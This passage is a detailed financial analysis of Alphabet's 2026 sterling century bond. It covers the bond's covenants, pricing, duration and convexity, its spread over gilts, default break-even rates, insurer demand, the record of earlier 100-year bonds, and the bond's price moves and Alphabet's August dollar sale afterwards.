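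The bond has no sinking fund, which is money that a borrower sets aside each year to repay a debt, so Alphabet must repay the full £1 billion at once in 2126. A fund would have been cheap, since about £810,000 a year invested at 4% grows to £1 billion in a century. Without one, holders must rely on whoever runs Alphabet in 2126 to find the money or borrow it.

### Break-ups, takeovers and new debt

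Holders have little protection if Alphabet merges or transfers its assets. If it merges into another company, that company must be American and take over the debt, and the merger must not leave the bonds in default. The same conditions apply if Alphabet transfers all or nearly all of its assets, unless it sells them for cash.

The exception for cash matters because Alphabet is allowed to pay any amount to its shareholders. It could sell Google for cash and pay them much of the money, and the buyer would owe the bondholders nothing. Creditors can usually challenge such a payment in court if it leaves a company unable to pay its debts, but they would have to prove that it did.

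A partial break-up would probably fall outside the clause. If Alphabet gave its shareholders separate shares in Google Cloud, for example, it would still hold most of its assets. The bondholders would then have a claim on a smaller company and no vote on the break-up.

Holders of the 100-year bond, like those of the dollar bonds, can't demand their money back after a takeover. Alphabet's lack of protections was less unusual than *Why Google just issued a rare 100-year bond* suggests. The article quoted analysts at Covenant Review, a firm that studies bond terms, as saying that Alphabet's bonds had "no meaningful restrictive covenants" while other technology giants' bonds had some. But Anthony Canales, the firm's head of global research, said that Oracle's and Meta's recent bonds lacked other basic protections as well, according to Reuters' *Alphabet bonds' lack of guardrails highlights investor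 confidence* (2026).

The bond's terms, like those of Alphabet's other bonds, don't limit how much new debt the company can take on. Alphabet can also sell more of the 2126 bond without asking the existing holders. Julia Khandoshko, chief executive of the broker Mind Money, told Reuters that weak terms would cause trouble when the bonds are resold, because "the next buyer has fewer 'rules' to rely on".

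The holders' strongest right is to demand immediate repayment of the full face value if Alphabet stops paying. Holders of a quarter of the bond, or £250 million, can do this once an interest payment is 30 days late. In a bankruptcy, the full amount falls due automatically. This helps the owner of a 100-year bond more than the owner of a short one, because a repayment due in 2126 becomes a claim for the full face value today.

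### What £100 in 2126 is worth today

A bond's price is the sum of its future payments, each reduced to allow for the wait. At a yield of 6.142%, £1 grows to about £388 in a hundred years, so a promise of £100 in 2126 is worth £100 ÷ 388, or about 26 pence, today. The interest payment due in one year is worth £5.77 today, the one due in 50 years 31 pence, and the last one less than 2 pence.

A formula adds up all hundred interest payments and the repayment. If C is the yearly interest and y is the yield,

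price = (C ÷ y) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + y)¹⁰⁰) + 100 ÷ (1 + y)¹⁰⁰.

With C at £6.125 and y at 6.1415% (the yield before rounding), the interest is worth £99.47 and the repayment 26 pence, for a total price of £99.73. Interest from the first twelve years accounts for just over half of the price.

The bond is worth the same, to within a penny, as a perpetual bond that would pay £6.125 a year forever and never repay the £100. Today's price depends heavily on Alphabet's ability to pay the interest through the 2030s and 2040s, and hardly at all on its ability to repay £1 billion in 2126.

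### How the price moves when yields change

The bond's duration is about 16.2, so its price should fall by about 16.2% when its yield rises by one percentage point. The 2058 bond has a duration of about 14. The extra 68 years add little duration because the payments in those years are worth little today.

Duration only approximates the change in a bond's price, and it is less accurate for larger changes in yield. The table compares this estimate with the exact price from the formula.

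| Yield | Price per £100 | Exact change | Change estimated from duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.14% | £147.07 | +£47.33 | +£32.40 |
| 5.14% | £119.00 | +£19.27 | +£16.20 |
| 6.14% (at the sale) | £99.73 | | |
| 7.14% | £85.78 | −£13.95 | −£16.20 |
| 8.14% | £75.24 | −£24.49 | −£32.40 |

A one-point rise in yield costs the holder about £14, while a one-point fall brings a gain of about £19. This asymmetry, called convexity, arises because the bond's duration changes with its yield. As the yield falls, distant payments make up more of the bond's value, so the price rises faster with each further fall. The opposite happens as the yield rises, so the price drops more slowly.

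Because of convexity, if the yield is equally likely to rise or fall by one percentage point, the holder gains £2.66 on average, even though the average yield hasn't changed. With half-point moves, the average gain is only about 65 pence, so convexity is worth more when interest rates are more volatile.

A one-point fall in long-term rates would raise the price of Alphabet's century bond by 19%, less than some enthusiasts claimed. The Daily Economy quoted the researcher Navnoor Bawa as saying that such a fall raises the price of a century bond by 40% to 50%. That is true of a century bond with a coupon and yield of 3%, which would gain about 43%, but Alphabet's bond would need a fall of about two points to gain as much. A higher coupon pays investors more of their money sooner, so the bond's price moves less when rates rise or fall.

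### Twice the spread, but almost the same yield

The 2126 bond's spread was twice the 2058 bond's, which suggests that lenders charged a lot for the additional years. The yields suggest otherwise.

| | 2058 bond | 2126 bond |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £1.25 billion | £1 billion |
| Coupon | 5.875% | 6.125% |
| Gilt used for comparison | due 2057 | due 2073 |
| Yield on that gilt | about 5.29% | 4.85% |
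| Spread | 60 basis points | 120 basis points |
| Yield on the Alphabet bond | about 5.89% | 6.05% |

The yields in the table are on the six-monthly basis. Of the 60 extra basis points of spread, about 44 come from the lower yield on the 2073 gilt, and only 16 are extra yield that Alphabet pays. City AM reported a spread of 70 basis points for the same bond because it used a 30-year gilt. Barry Jones, chief investment officer at the pensions consultancy Isio, told Gerrard that the spread was hard to work out because there is "no equivalent risk-free asset". Even the 2073 gilt falls due 52 years before Alphabet's bond.

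The British government pays less to borrow until 2073 than until 2057, although lenders usually want more for waiting longer. The asset manager Aberdeen's article *Ultra-long gilts are under pension scheme scrutiny* (2025) attributes most of this difference to pension schemes. The 2073 gilt is the only one that suits a scheme with pensions to pay in 50 years, and the government has issued very little more of it. Aberdeen calls the buyers "price agnostic", meaning they buy the gilt whatever it yields.

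In April 2025, the interest rate on a single payment due in 50 years was nearly one percentage point below the rate on one due in 30 years, according to Aberdeen. The gap had historically been about 0.2 points. The ordinary yields on 30-year and 50-year gilts differ by less, because each yield also reflects the interest paid in earlier years.

Convexity probably explains part of the gap too. If the 2058 and 2126 bonds had the same yield, a trader could buy £100 of the 2126 bond and bet against about £115 of the 2058 bond, so that the effects of small changes in yield cancelled out. The trader would then make roughly 60 pence if both yields rose by a point, and roughly £1 if both fell by a point. Demand for this trade would push up the longer bond's price, which would lower its yield. Prakken (1998) gives convexity as a reason why yields sometimes level off at long maturities.

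Schaefer and Brown (2001), in *Why long term forward interest rates almost always slope downward*, found the same pattern in American and British government bonds. A forward rate is the interest rate that today's bond prices imply for a loan starting at a future date. Forward rates for the distant future persistently fall as the date gets later, and Schaefer and Brown showed that volatile interest rates produce this slope. So even without the pension schemes, the 2073 gilt would probably yield somewhat less than one might expect. But convexity is not new, so it can't easily explain why the gap grew from 0.2 points to almost one.

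The pension schemes' demand could also weaken. Aberdeen suggested that schemes could value their promises using only gilts of up to 40 years, and calculated that this would change the total value by less than 0.4%. If many schemes did so and stopped buying the 2073 gilt, its yield would rise. The spread on Alphabet's bond could then shrink even if lenders' view of Alphabet stayed the same.

The 16 basis points are therefore a better measure of what lenders received for the years after 2058. The 2058 bond cost about £98.50 at its yield. The 2126 bond cost £99.73, about £1.20 more, and pays an extra 25 pence a year. In 2058 an investor in the shorter bond gets £100 back, while an investor in the longer one has a bond with 68 years to run. If both reinvest their interest at the 2058 bond's yield, the investor in the longer bond comes out ahead as long as it sells for more than about £85 in 2058.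 That requires lenders in 2058 to demand a yield of no more than about 7.2% from Alphabet, roughly one percentage point more than in 2026.

That is a fair margin against a moderate rise in interest rates. It offers much less protection if Alphabet is in decline by then but still paying its debts. In that case, the owner of the 2058 bond would be repaid the full £100, while the owner of the 2126 bond would have to keep it or sell at the market price.

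### How many defaults the spread would cover

Imagine a hundred companies like Alphabet, each owing £100 on a bond with a spread of 120 basis points. Together they pay lenders £120 a year more than the government would. If one of them defaults and lenders recover 40% of what it owed, a common assumption for unsecured bonds, the loss is £60. Two defaults a year would use up the whole spread, so the break-even default rate is about 2% a year. In general,

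break-even default rate = spread ÷ (1 − share recovered).

Lenders might recover less from Alphabet, because the creditors of Google and the other subsidiaries have first claim on those companies' assets. If they recovered nothing, the break-even rate would be 1.2%. If the lenders' alternative was the 2057 gilt rather than the 2073 gilt, the spread was about 76 basis points, and the break-even rate with a 40% recovery would be about 1.3%.

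Companies with ratings like Alphabet's have defaulted at rates far below any of these. The table uses figures from S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), which covers 1981 to 2024.

| Rating at the start of the year | Average default rate per year | Worst year |
|---|---|---|
| AA (includes Alphabet's AA+) | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.99% |
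| BB | 0.56% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 13.84% |

The break-even rate of 2% is a hundred times the average default rate for AA companies and five times the rate in their worst year, 2008. It lies between the averages for BB and B, which are both junk ratings. Sheridan (2026), writing for the Australian bond broker FIIG, reported that no company with an investment-grade rating (BBB− or higher) defaulted in 2025.

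But the AA average covers companies rated AA at the start of each year, and companies usually lose a high rating well before they fail. Of the 130 rated companies that defaulted in 2024, all but one began the year with a junk rating, according to S&P Global. An investor who buys a new one-year AA bond every year can switch companies as the old ones weaken. The buyer of a 100-year bond stays with one company through every downgrade unless they sell.

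A more realistic test assumes that Alphabet declines, with the default risk of an AA-rated company for 20 years, a BBB-rated company for the next 20, and a B-rated company from then on. If bondholders recovered 40% in a default, expected losses would account for only about 20 of the 120 basis points, because most of the bond's value comes from the years before the decline. Expected losses would account for the full 120 only if Alphabet fell to a B rating within about five years and stayed there.

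On this evidence the lenders were well paid for the risk of default, but the evidence is limited for such a long loan. S&P's records span 44 years, less than half the life of the bond. AA companies defaulted in only two of those years, 1999 and 2008, and a few more defaults would have changed the average considerably. The records also cover a period in which most large economies were stable and governments often rescued companies in trouble. Jones told Gerrard that credit analysis of the bond was "quite hard", since nobody knows what the world will look like in 2126.

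A default rate is also an average across many companies, while the holder of this bond is exposed to only one. If Alphabet had a 2% chance of default every year, it would have only about a 13% chance of reaching 2126 without defaulting. The spread would still cover the expected loss, because a default in 2090 would cost today's buyer very little. But a default in 2036 would be disastrous for anyone who had put much of their money into the bond.

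Holders who may need to sell can also lose money without a default. If lenders demand another half a percentage point from Alphabet, the price drops by about £7.50, which wipes out more than six years of the spread. An equal rise in gilt yields lowers the price by the same amount, though insurers and pension funds can often ignore it. For an investor with no pensions to pay, 120 basis points is generous compensation for the risk of default but little protection against a fall in the price.

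## Who lends for 100 years, and how earlier century bonds turned out

Insurers and pension funds have the best reason to buy a bond that runs until 2126, because they owe people money for decades and can often ignore changes in its price. Most accounts of the sale assume they bought it, with little direct evidence. Earlier buyers of century bonds lost the most when interest rates rose, and few lost money because a borrower failed.

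### Matching a pension with a bond

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises retired employees a set income for life, usually based on their salary and years of service. An insurer that sells annuities makes the same kind of promise in return for a lump sum. Many British schemes closed to new members long ago, and some now pay an insurer to take over their promises.

Suppose an insurer owes six pensioners £10,000 a year each. If it buys £1 million of Alphabet's 2126 bond, it receives £61,250 a year and can pay all six from the interest. If it buys a ten-year bond with a 6% coupon instead, the interest covers all six only until 2036, when the insurer gets its £1 million back and has to lend it again. If yields have dropped to 4% by then, it will earn £40,000 a year, enough for four of them.

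The 2126 bond is an imperfect match for an insurer's pension payments, because it pays interest for 100 years and hardly anyone who draws a pension today will be alive in 40. But the first 40 years of interest account for about 91% of the bond's price, so the insurer pays little for the later years. Inflation is a bigger problem, because many pensions rise with prices while the bond's interest is fixed.

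British insurance rules reward this kind of matching. An insurer must hold enough assets to cover its promises, and it normally values those promises with an interest rate close to the risk-free one. If it holds bonds whose payments match its annuities, the regulator lets it use a higher rate. The increase is called the matching adjustment:

matching adjustment = spread on the bonds − allowance for defaults and downgrades.

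Suppose an insurer owes £1 million a year for 30 years. At a risk-free rate of 5%, those payments are worth £15.37 million today. If its bonds have a spread of 1.2 percentage points and the allowance is 0.45 points (an invented figure), it can discount them at 5.75%, which lowers their value to £14.14 million. The insurer then needs £1.23 million less to cover the same pensions. It gets this benefit immediately, but it will earn the extra interest over 30 years, and only if the borrowers pay.

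Gilts have no such spread, so an insurer has a reason to prefer a long corporate bond to a gilt. The rules also require payments that the borrower can't cut short without proper compensation. Alphabet's make-whole clause helps meet this requirement, because an insurer repaid early would normally get enough to replace most of the lost income.

### Fewer long gilts, and fewer buyers for them

Nicholas Elfner of Breckinridge Capital Advisors, quoted in RTÉ's *Alphabet sells rare 100-year bond to fund AI expansion as spending surges*, attributed the demand to a "relative dearth" of long corporate bonds. The British government has also been selling fewer long gilts, which it defines as those with maturities of more than 15 years.

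| Financial year | Stage | Long gilt sales | Share of all gilt sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Plan, March 2025 | £40.2 billion | 13.4% |
| 2025–26 | Plan, April 2025 | £29.8 billion | 10.0% |
| 2025–26 | Plan, November 2025 | £28.7 billion | 9.5% |
| 2025–26 | Actual | £32.7 billion | 10.8% |
| 2026–27 | Plan, March 2026 | £23.0 billion | 9.1% |

The 2025–26 figures come from the UK Debt Management Office's *DMO Annual Review 2025-26* (2026), and the plan for 2026–27 comes from HM Treasury's *Debt Management Report 2026-27* (2026). The government has left £30.5 billion of the 2026–27 total unallocated and could use some of that for long gilts.

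Even the £32.7 billion overstates the supply of very long bonds. About half of it, £16.6 billion, was a single gilt due in 2041, which only just counts as long. The government had also cancelled every auction of long gilts planned for January to March 2026, according to MNI (2025), so Alphabet faced little competition when it sold its bond.

The British government cut its sales of long gilts because of what HM Treasury called "declining demand for long-dated conventional gilts", particularly from British pension funds. Jessica Pulay, who runs the Debt Management Office, gave a similar reason in MNI's *UK Gilt Issuance Driven By Demand, Value*. Yields also suggest weaker demand. Over the year to March 2026, the yield on 50-year gilts rose by 39 basis points, compared with 28 for 30-year gilts, despite the smaller supply.

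Demand for long corporate bonds can grow while demand for long gilts shrinks. When a pension scheme transfers its pension obligations to an insurer, it often hands over gilts too, and the insurer has a reason to swap some of them for bonds that earn a matching adjustment. This would help to explain why investors bid so heavily for Alphabet's long sterling bonds. This demand depends on insurance rules, which a government can change well before 2126.

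### What anyone knows about the buyers

Early reports on the day of the sale put orders for the 100-year bond at £5.75 billion, with Alphabet expected to sell £750 million. It eventually sold £1 billion and received about £9.5 billion of orders. Orders rose from about £7.70 to £9.50 for every £1 on sale, even though Alphabet had increased the amount by a third. These totals have the same weaknesses as the dollar order book, and knowing who bid would be more informative than knowing how much they bid.

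Alphabet and its banks have not published a list of who received the bonds. Professional Adviser's *Google's rare 100-year bond issue met with adviser scepticism* named pension funds as typical buyers of century bonds, and Venizelos called such bonds attractive to insurers and pension funds. Both were describing the usual buyers of century bonds, not the buyers of this one. Ashworth suggested that reinsurers had asked for the bond, but he was guessing. The investment blog findvalue23, in *Study*, stated that the buyers were pension funds and life insurers but gave no evidence.

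Insurers probably bought a good part of the 100-year bond, since they have the clearest reason to and £1 billion is a small sum for the industry. But century bonds also end up in ordinary investment funds. In 2013 the fund manager Loomis Sayles held about $19.4 million of J.C. Penney's 100-year bond, according to *JCPenney's 100-Year Bond Gamble Falls Apart*, a Reuters report reprinted by Business Insider.

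Some bidders may have wanted the bond mainly for its convexity. A hedge fund can profit from convexity without caring about Alphabet or pensions, and it will sell when it finds a better trade. GlobalCapital thought buyers were at least confident they could later sell the bond to someone who does expect Alphabet to last.

That confidence is hard to test because only EDF, Oxford University and the Wellcome Trust had sold 100-year bonds in sterling before, and no gilt matures after the 2073–74 financial year. Piers Ronan of Truist Securities told RTÉ that the bond's "duration risk is not much higher than the 30-year", which is right about interest rates, but anyone who wants to get their money out of a century bond in the next few decades must find a buyer.

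### How earlier century bonds turned out

American railways often borrowed for 50 or 100 years in the second half of the nineteenth century, according to the historians Sidney Homer and Richard Sylla, cited in BloombergQuint's *The Perils of the Ultra Long View on Bonds* (2016). Modern 100-year company bonds began in July 1993, when Disney sold one and Coca-Cola followed a day later.

| Borrower | Sold | Amount | Coupon | Outcome, with price per 100 of face value in early 2026 |
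|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney | 1993 | $300 million | 7.55% | Repaid early in 2023, at 103 |
| Coca-Cola | 1993 | $150 million | 7.375% | Still paying; 123.5 |
| IBM | 1996 | $850 million | 7.125% | Still paying; 122.5 |
| J.C. Penney | 1997 | $500 million | 7.625% | Bankrupt in 2020 |
| Motorola | 1997 | $300 million | 5.22% | Still paying; 82.4 |
| EDF (sterling) | 2014 | £1.35 billion | 6% | Still paying |
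| Argentina | 2017 | $2.75 billion | 7.125% | Defaulted in 2020 |
| Austria | 2017 | €3.5 billion | 2.1% | Still paying; 58.6 |
| Oxford University | 2017 | £750 million | 2.544% | Still paying; down more than two-thirds in five years |
| Wellcome Trust | 2018 | £750 million | 2.517% | Still paying |
| Austria | 2020 | €5.95 billion | 0.85% | Still paying; 30.9 |

The prices of the company bonds and Austria's 2020 bond come from findvalue23, the price of Austria's 2017 bond from GlobalCapital, and the fall in Oxford's bond from City AM. Some details vary between reports. For example, City AM put IBM's bond at $500 million, and Business Insider gave J.C. Penney's coupon as 7.375%. The J.C. Penney figure is probably an error, because the same article reported a yield of 11.38% at 67 cents on the dollar, which fits a coupon of 7.625%.

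#### Losses from rising interest rates

Austria has never missed a payment on its 2020 bond, yet someone who bought it at the first sale had lost almost two-thirds of their money by early 2026, even counting the interest. Buyers of Argentina's bond lost less, about a fifth, when the country defaulted. They had paid about $90 per $100 of face value, collected about $18 in interest, and received new bonds that analysts valued at roughly $55 when the deal was agreed.

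Two century bonds sold by the railway company Norfolk Southern show the effect of interest rates alone. The first, sold in 1997, has a coupon of 7.9%, and the second, sold in 2021, has a coupon of 4.1%. findvalue23 gave prices of $130.80 for the older bond and $68.70 for the newer one. Both prices imply a yield of about 6%, so lenders saw the same risk in each. The 1997 buyers did well and the 2021 buyers did badly because of the interest rates at the time they lent.

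Low coupons made the losses worse. Austria's 2020 bond had a duration of about 67 when it was sold, compared with 42 for its 2017 bond, 36 for Oxford's and 16 for Alphabet's. When yields rose by just over two percentage points, the price of the 2020 bond fell by more than two-thirds. The same rise would cut the price of Alphabet's bond by about a quarter.

GlobalCapital used Austria's bonds to warn that even a small rise in rates could cause Alphabet's buyers "sharp pain". *Milestone Alphabet century bond already under pressure* (Lyon, 2026) reports that the bond had already lost more than 7% by late July. But interest rates alone could not easily cause losses on Austria's scale, because the yield would have to reach almost 20% for the price to drop to £31.

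Holders who gained from falling rates did not always keep the whole gain. Disney had reserved the right to repay its bond from July 2023 at 103.02% of face value, according to a University of Washington teaching case, and findvalue23 reported that it did so that year. Coca-Cola had no such right, and its bond was still worth $123.50 in early 2026. In 1993 lenders charged Disney 7.55% and Coca-Cola 7.455%, according to The Seattle Times' *Coca-Cola Follows Disney In Selling 100-Year Bonds* (1993). The extra interest from Disney, less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, was all that lenders received for the repayment option and any difference in credit risk.

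#### Losses from default and decline

J.C. Penney paid interest for 23 years before it went bankrupt. An investor who bought the bond in 1997, held it throughout and recovered nothing in the bankruptcy still earned a little over 5% a year, compared with the yield of about 6.6% on 30-year Treasuries at the time of the sale. Someone who bought at 67 cents on the dollar in 2013 did much worse, collecting only about 50 cents of interest before the payments stopped.

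How well the first buyer does therefore depends heavily on how old the bond is when the borrower fails. A high coupon returns the original investment within about 13 years, and later payments are profit. Alphabet's 6.125% coupon will take a little over 16 years to return the investment.

Lenders have lost surprisingly little when a company declined but did not default. IBM no longer dominates technology as it once did, and rating agencies have downgraded it several times, but its bond was worth $122.50 in early 2026. Falling interest rates had raised the bond's price by more than any increase in its credit spread had lowered it.

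Motorola's bond looks worse at $82.40, but Motorola likely sold it far below its face value. At a yield of 7.25%, a bond with its 5.22% coupon would have cost about $72, so the original buyers would have a gain. findvalue23 took the coupon to mean that lenders had accepted a lower return from Motorola than from the US government, which is less likely.

A borrower's decline can still hurt a lender who needs to sell, and so can rising interest rates. J.C. Penney's bond dropped 21% between mid-May and the autumn of 2013 as the company's sales collapsed. The AAA-rated bond of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dropped 19.3% over roughly the same period because interest rates rose.

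### Do century bonds mark the top of a market?

People who repeat this saying rarely say which market they mean. As a forecast for shares, it was about three years early in 1997. For bonds, a top would mean that prices fell and yields rose soon after the century bonds appeared.

By that standard, the 1990s bonds were a bad signal. Yields rose in 1994, then fell for most of the next quarter-century. Investors who bought in 1993 and 1997 earned more than 7% a year, while new lenders had to accept much less.

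The next revival also produced a false alarm. In May 2011, two American borrowers sold century bonds within ten days of each other, and Euromoney published *Century-bond flurry signals US market has peaked*. A second version of the article, *Long duration bonds*, quoted a Barclays banker, Justin D'Ercole, who wondered whether companies would still be able to sell such long bonds in a year's time. MIT sold a 100-year bond that same month with a 5.6% coupon. More than two years later, even after bond prices fell sharply in 2013, it yielded only 4.88%, so its first buyers were still ahead.

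EDF borrowed in dollars and sterling in 2014, when prominent investors were saying corporate bonds were "at their most overvalued level ever", according to Quartz's *Nobody who bought these French bonds is likely to live long enough*. Long-term yields in Europe kept falling for most of the next six years.

The saying that century bonds mark the top of the market fits 2020 well, but 2017 less well. Austria's 2017 bond more than doubled in price by the summer of 2019, before the losses began.

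The pattern sometimes appears because borrowers sell more century bonds when yields are low, to lock in those rates, and low yields have more room to rise than to fall. RTÉ reported that sales grew in the years of very low rates after 2008 and declined after 2022. Alphabet borrowed at about 6%, much closer to the coupons of the 1990s than to Austria's. Its buyers will gain if rates fall as they did then, but the sale of the bond isn't evidence that they will.

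### What the academic evidence adds

A proposed tax change may have contributed as much as optimism to the record number of century bonds sold in 1997. *Century Bonds*, by Chan, Viswanath and Wong, examines 44 of them sold in the United States between 1993 and 1998. In December 1995 the US Treasury had proposed to stop companies deducting the interest on bonds longer than 40 years. Two congressional committees said that any bond sold before the law changed should keep its deduction, which gave companies a reason to sell quickly. Companies sold 38 of the 44 bonds in the following three years.

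Of the 39 bonds whose terms Chan and colleagues could check, 32 let the company repay early or shorten the bond if it lost the tax deduction, so the tax benefit clearly mattered to the borrowers. But the study found little sign that it was their main motive. Only about 59% of the companies paid more tax relative to their assets than their industry's average, a result that could easily be chance.

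Shareholders don't seem to have read the bonds as a warning either. On average, a company's shares beat the market by 0.35% over the three days around the announcement, which was not statistically different from zero. Chan and colleagues could find announcement dates for only 13 bonds, too few to detect a small effect, and a three-day test can't show whether the whole market was near a peak.

They also asked whether century bonds behave more like debt or like shares. Ordinary debt makes a company's shares more sensitive to swings in the stock market, because lenders get paid first. Companies with more century bonds had less sensitive shares, as if the bondholders were bearing some of the shareholders' risk. That fits the worry that Alphabet's lenders have taken on part of the uncertainty about AI without a share of the profits. But century bonds made up only 1.3% of these companies' combined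 debt and market value on average. So small an amount probably did not change how the shares behaved, and some other difference between the companies may explain the result.

The borrowers were quite different from Alphabet. Most were large for their industry, but only about 27% had a higher ratio of market value to book value than their industry's average, which suggests that investors expected them to grow slowly. It is easier to imagine a slow-growing railway or drinks company still operating in a hundred years than a technology company whose main business is changing quickly.

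No one can work out a reliable failure rate from the famous cases either. findvalue23 listed eight company bonds, of which one defaulted. Even if the eight were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. They aren't random, because people remember Disney's success and J.C. Penney's bankruptcy and forget the dozens of bonds in between. The list starts in 1993, so it also leaves out the nineteenth-century railways. By the mid-1890s, receivers were running roughly a quarter of America's railway mileage. The oldest bond in the table that is still paying, Coca-Cola's, has completed only a third of its term.

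## What the bonds have traded at since, and what Alphabet now pays

Alphabet's long-term dollar and sterling bonds from February had lost about a tenth of their value by the summer, not counting interest payments. When Alphabet sold dollar bonds again in August, it had to pay coupons about three-quarters of a percentage point higher than in February. Interest rates rose for almost every borrower over those months, so only part of either change reflects what lenders think of Alphabet.

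### Prices since the sale

| Bond | When | Price per 100 of face value | Yield at that price | Yield at the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar, due 2031 | by April | 99.66 | 4.2% | about 4.1% |
| US dollar, due 2056 | by April | 100.07 | 5.6% | about 5.7% |
| Swiss franc, due 2036 | by May | 99.76 | 1.3% | about 1.3% |
| Sterling, due 2126 | 23 July | 89.98 | 6.8% | 6.1% |
| US dollar, due 2031 | 2 November | 95.43 | 5.3% | about 4.1% |

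The spring prices come from three pages on the German finance website onvista: *Alphabet Inc. DL-Notes 2026(26/31)*, *Alphabet Inc. DL-Notes 2026(26/56)* and *Alphabet Inc. SF-Notes 2026(26/36)*. The site doesn't date its quotes, so they could be some weeks older than the table suggests. All three bonds were still close to the price buyers had paid.

The 100-year bond fell below £90 for the first time on 23 July, when dealers quoted it at £89.98, according to the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press. That was 9.8% below the £99.73 at which Alphabet had sold it. A day earlier, Lyon had put the loss at more than 7%. The two figures may well be consistent, because holders had also earned about £2.70 of interest by then, which reduces the loss to 7.1%.

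The July quote is a bid, the price at which a dealer will buy. Dealers sell at a slightly higher price, and on the 2056 dollar bond the gap was about $1. If the gap on the 100-year bond was similar, about 50 pence of the fall is the dealer's margin. The July quote is also the latest reported price for the 100-year bond and is now more than four months old.

### How much of the fall was about Alphabet

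At £89.98, the 100-year bond yields 6.81% a year, up from 6.14% at the sale. On the six-monthly basis that sterling traders use, the yield rose 65 basis points, from 6.05% to 6.70%. Cailian Press reported that the spread over gilts had reached 139.8 basis points, compared with 120 in February. If both spreads use the same gilt, about 20 basis points of the rise came from lenders wanting more to lend to Alphabet, and the other 45 came from higher gilt yields.

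But Cailian Press described its benchmark only as a risk-free rate. Reports in February were often as vague. Semafor's *Google goes long with 100-year bond* (2026) put the spread at 120 basis points above "UK gilts" without specifying which gilt. The choice matters because the bond's February spread over a 30-year gilt was only about 70 basis points.

If Alphabet's bond yielded 6.70% with a spread of about 1.40 points, its benchmark yielded about 5.3%. The 30-year gilt probably isn't the benchmark, because it already yielded that much in February and gilt yields had climbed since. The 2073 gilt fits better, because it yielded 4.85% in February and a rise to 5.3% by July would match the general rise in long-term rates.

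The 139.8 could instead be a spread over interest-rate swaps, contracts whose rates traders also treat as nearly risk-free. In that case it isn't comparable with February's 120, and nobody can use these numbers to work out how much each cause contributed to the fall.

On the more likely reading, gilts caused £6.75 of the £9.75 fall, or about 70%, and Alphabet's wider spread caused the other £3. Gilts may have caused more, because 139.8 was the highest spread the bond had reached and may not have been the spread on 23 July.

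Gilt yields rose mainly because of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February, 18 days after Alphabet sold the bond. Lyon reported that the war made investors expect more inflation, which reduces what a fixed payment far in the future will buy. Britain suffered more than most countries because it imports much of its energy and its electricity is expensive. British politics also unsettled investors. GlobalCapital's *Political jitters pushed aside as Gilts are swept up* described a new prime minister and a surprise choice of chancellor, but treated oil at more than $100 a barrel as the stronger influence on gilts.

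Gilt yields were higher still in September, when the government sold a 30-year gilt at 5.82%. That was the highest yield at any gilt sale since the Debt Management Office opened in 1998, according to a news report published by the stock exchange operator Euronext. In February a gilt of similar maturity had yielded about 5.29%. If the 2073 gilt's yield rose by the same 53 basis points, and Alphabet's spread was between 120 and 140 basis points, the 100-year bond was worth between £89 and £92 in September, close to its July price.

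These figures give some support to Ralph's remark that 100-year bonds tend to appear at the top of a market, since bond prices fell soon after Alphabet sold this one. But the theory behind the remark is that such bonds sell when lenders are overconfident, and overconfidence did not cause the war or the rise in oil prices. Only the £3 is evidence that lenders had charged Alphabet too little. On the day the bond fell below £90, Michael Teig, a credit strategist at the bank UniCredit, wrote that wider spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had renewed investors' debate about whether the companies' business models could support such heavy capital expenditure.

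### What the fall means for holders and for Alphabet

An investor who bought in February and never sells still gets £6.125 a year for every £100 of face value, as long as Alphabet keeps paying. But the investor would have got a better rate by waiting. Bonds bought for £1 million in February bring in about £61,400 a year, whereas the same sum spent on 23 July would bring in about £68,100.

For a pension scheme that values its promises using gilt yields, the drop in the value of those promises offsets most of the £6.75 but none of the £3.

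An insurer that uses the matching adjustment may recover some of the £3, because a wider spread increases the adjustment unless the allowance for defaults and downgrades rises as much. The bond has so far worked for these investors roughly as its supporters said it would.

Ordinary bond funds must mark to market, which means valuing their holdings at today's price whatever they expect to receive later. A fund holding bonds with a face value of £10 million had lost £975,000 on the price by 23 July and earned about £268,000 in interest. If clients withdraw money in response, the fund may have to sell some of the bonds, which would make the loss on those bonds permanent. GlobalCapital had warned in February that a small rise in rates would hurt such holders, and rates rose by two-thirds of a percentage point to cause this loss.

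Alphabet pays £61.25 million a year whatever happens to the bond's price. If it had sold the bond at July's yield, it would have paid about £6.7 million more each year. This is good evidence for Ashworth's view that the company borrowed sensibly while lenders were eager. Luck also played a large part, since most of the saving comes from the rise in gilt yields and the war.

Alphabet can't easily turn this advantage into cash. At July's price it could have bought back the whole bond for about £900 million and cancelled £1 billion of debt. But if it had borrowed the £900 million for another century at 6.81%, the interest would have been £61.3 million a year, almost exactly what it pays now.

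### The August dollar sale

On 6 August Alphabet sold $25 billion of dollar bonds in ten tranches. *Alphabet $25 billion notes offering*, by Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the banks, lists the terms. Seven tranches have the same length as a bond from the February sale, so their coupons are directly comparable.

| Length of loan | Coupon, February | Coupon, August | Increase in percentage points | Amount sold in August |
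|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.70% | 4.625% | 0.925 | $2 billion |
| 5 years | 4.10% | 4.875% | 0.775 | $3.5 billion |
| 7 years | 4.40% | 5.20% | 0.80 | $2.5 billion |
| 10 years | 4.80% | 5.45% | 0.65 | $4.5 billion |
| 20 years | 5.50% | 6.25% | 0.75 | $3 billion |
| 30 years | 5.65% | 6.375% | 0.725 | $4.5 billion |
| 40 years | 5.75% | 6.50% | 0.75 | $2.5 billion |

The other three tranches are a $1.25 billion two-year bond with a 4.5% coupon and two floating-rate notes, totaling $1.25 billion, whose interest moves with short-term rates.

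On the seven bonds in the table, Alphabet pays about $169 million a year more than it would at February's coupons. The difference is about 0.1% of the cash its operations brought in during 2025.

Part of the increase was specific to Alphabet. The later 40-year bond's spread over Treasuries was 130 basis points, compared with 95 in February. The 35-basis-point widening accounts for a little under half of the 75-basis-point rise in the coupon, and higher Treasury yields account for the rest. The wider spread costs Alphabet an extra $8.75 million a year on this tranche. It is also stronger evidence of an increase specific to Alphabet than the 100-year bond's wider spread, because both 40-year spreads are on dollar bonds sold in the same market.

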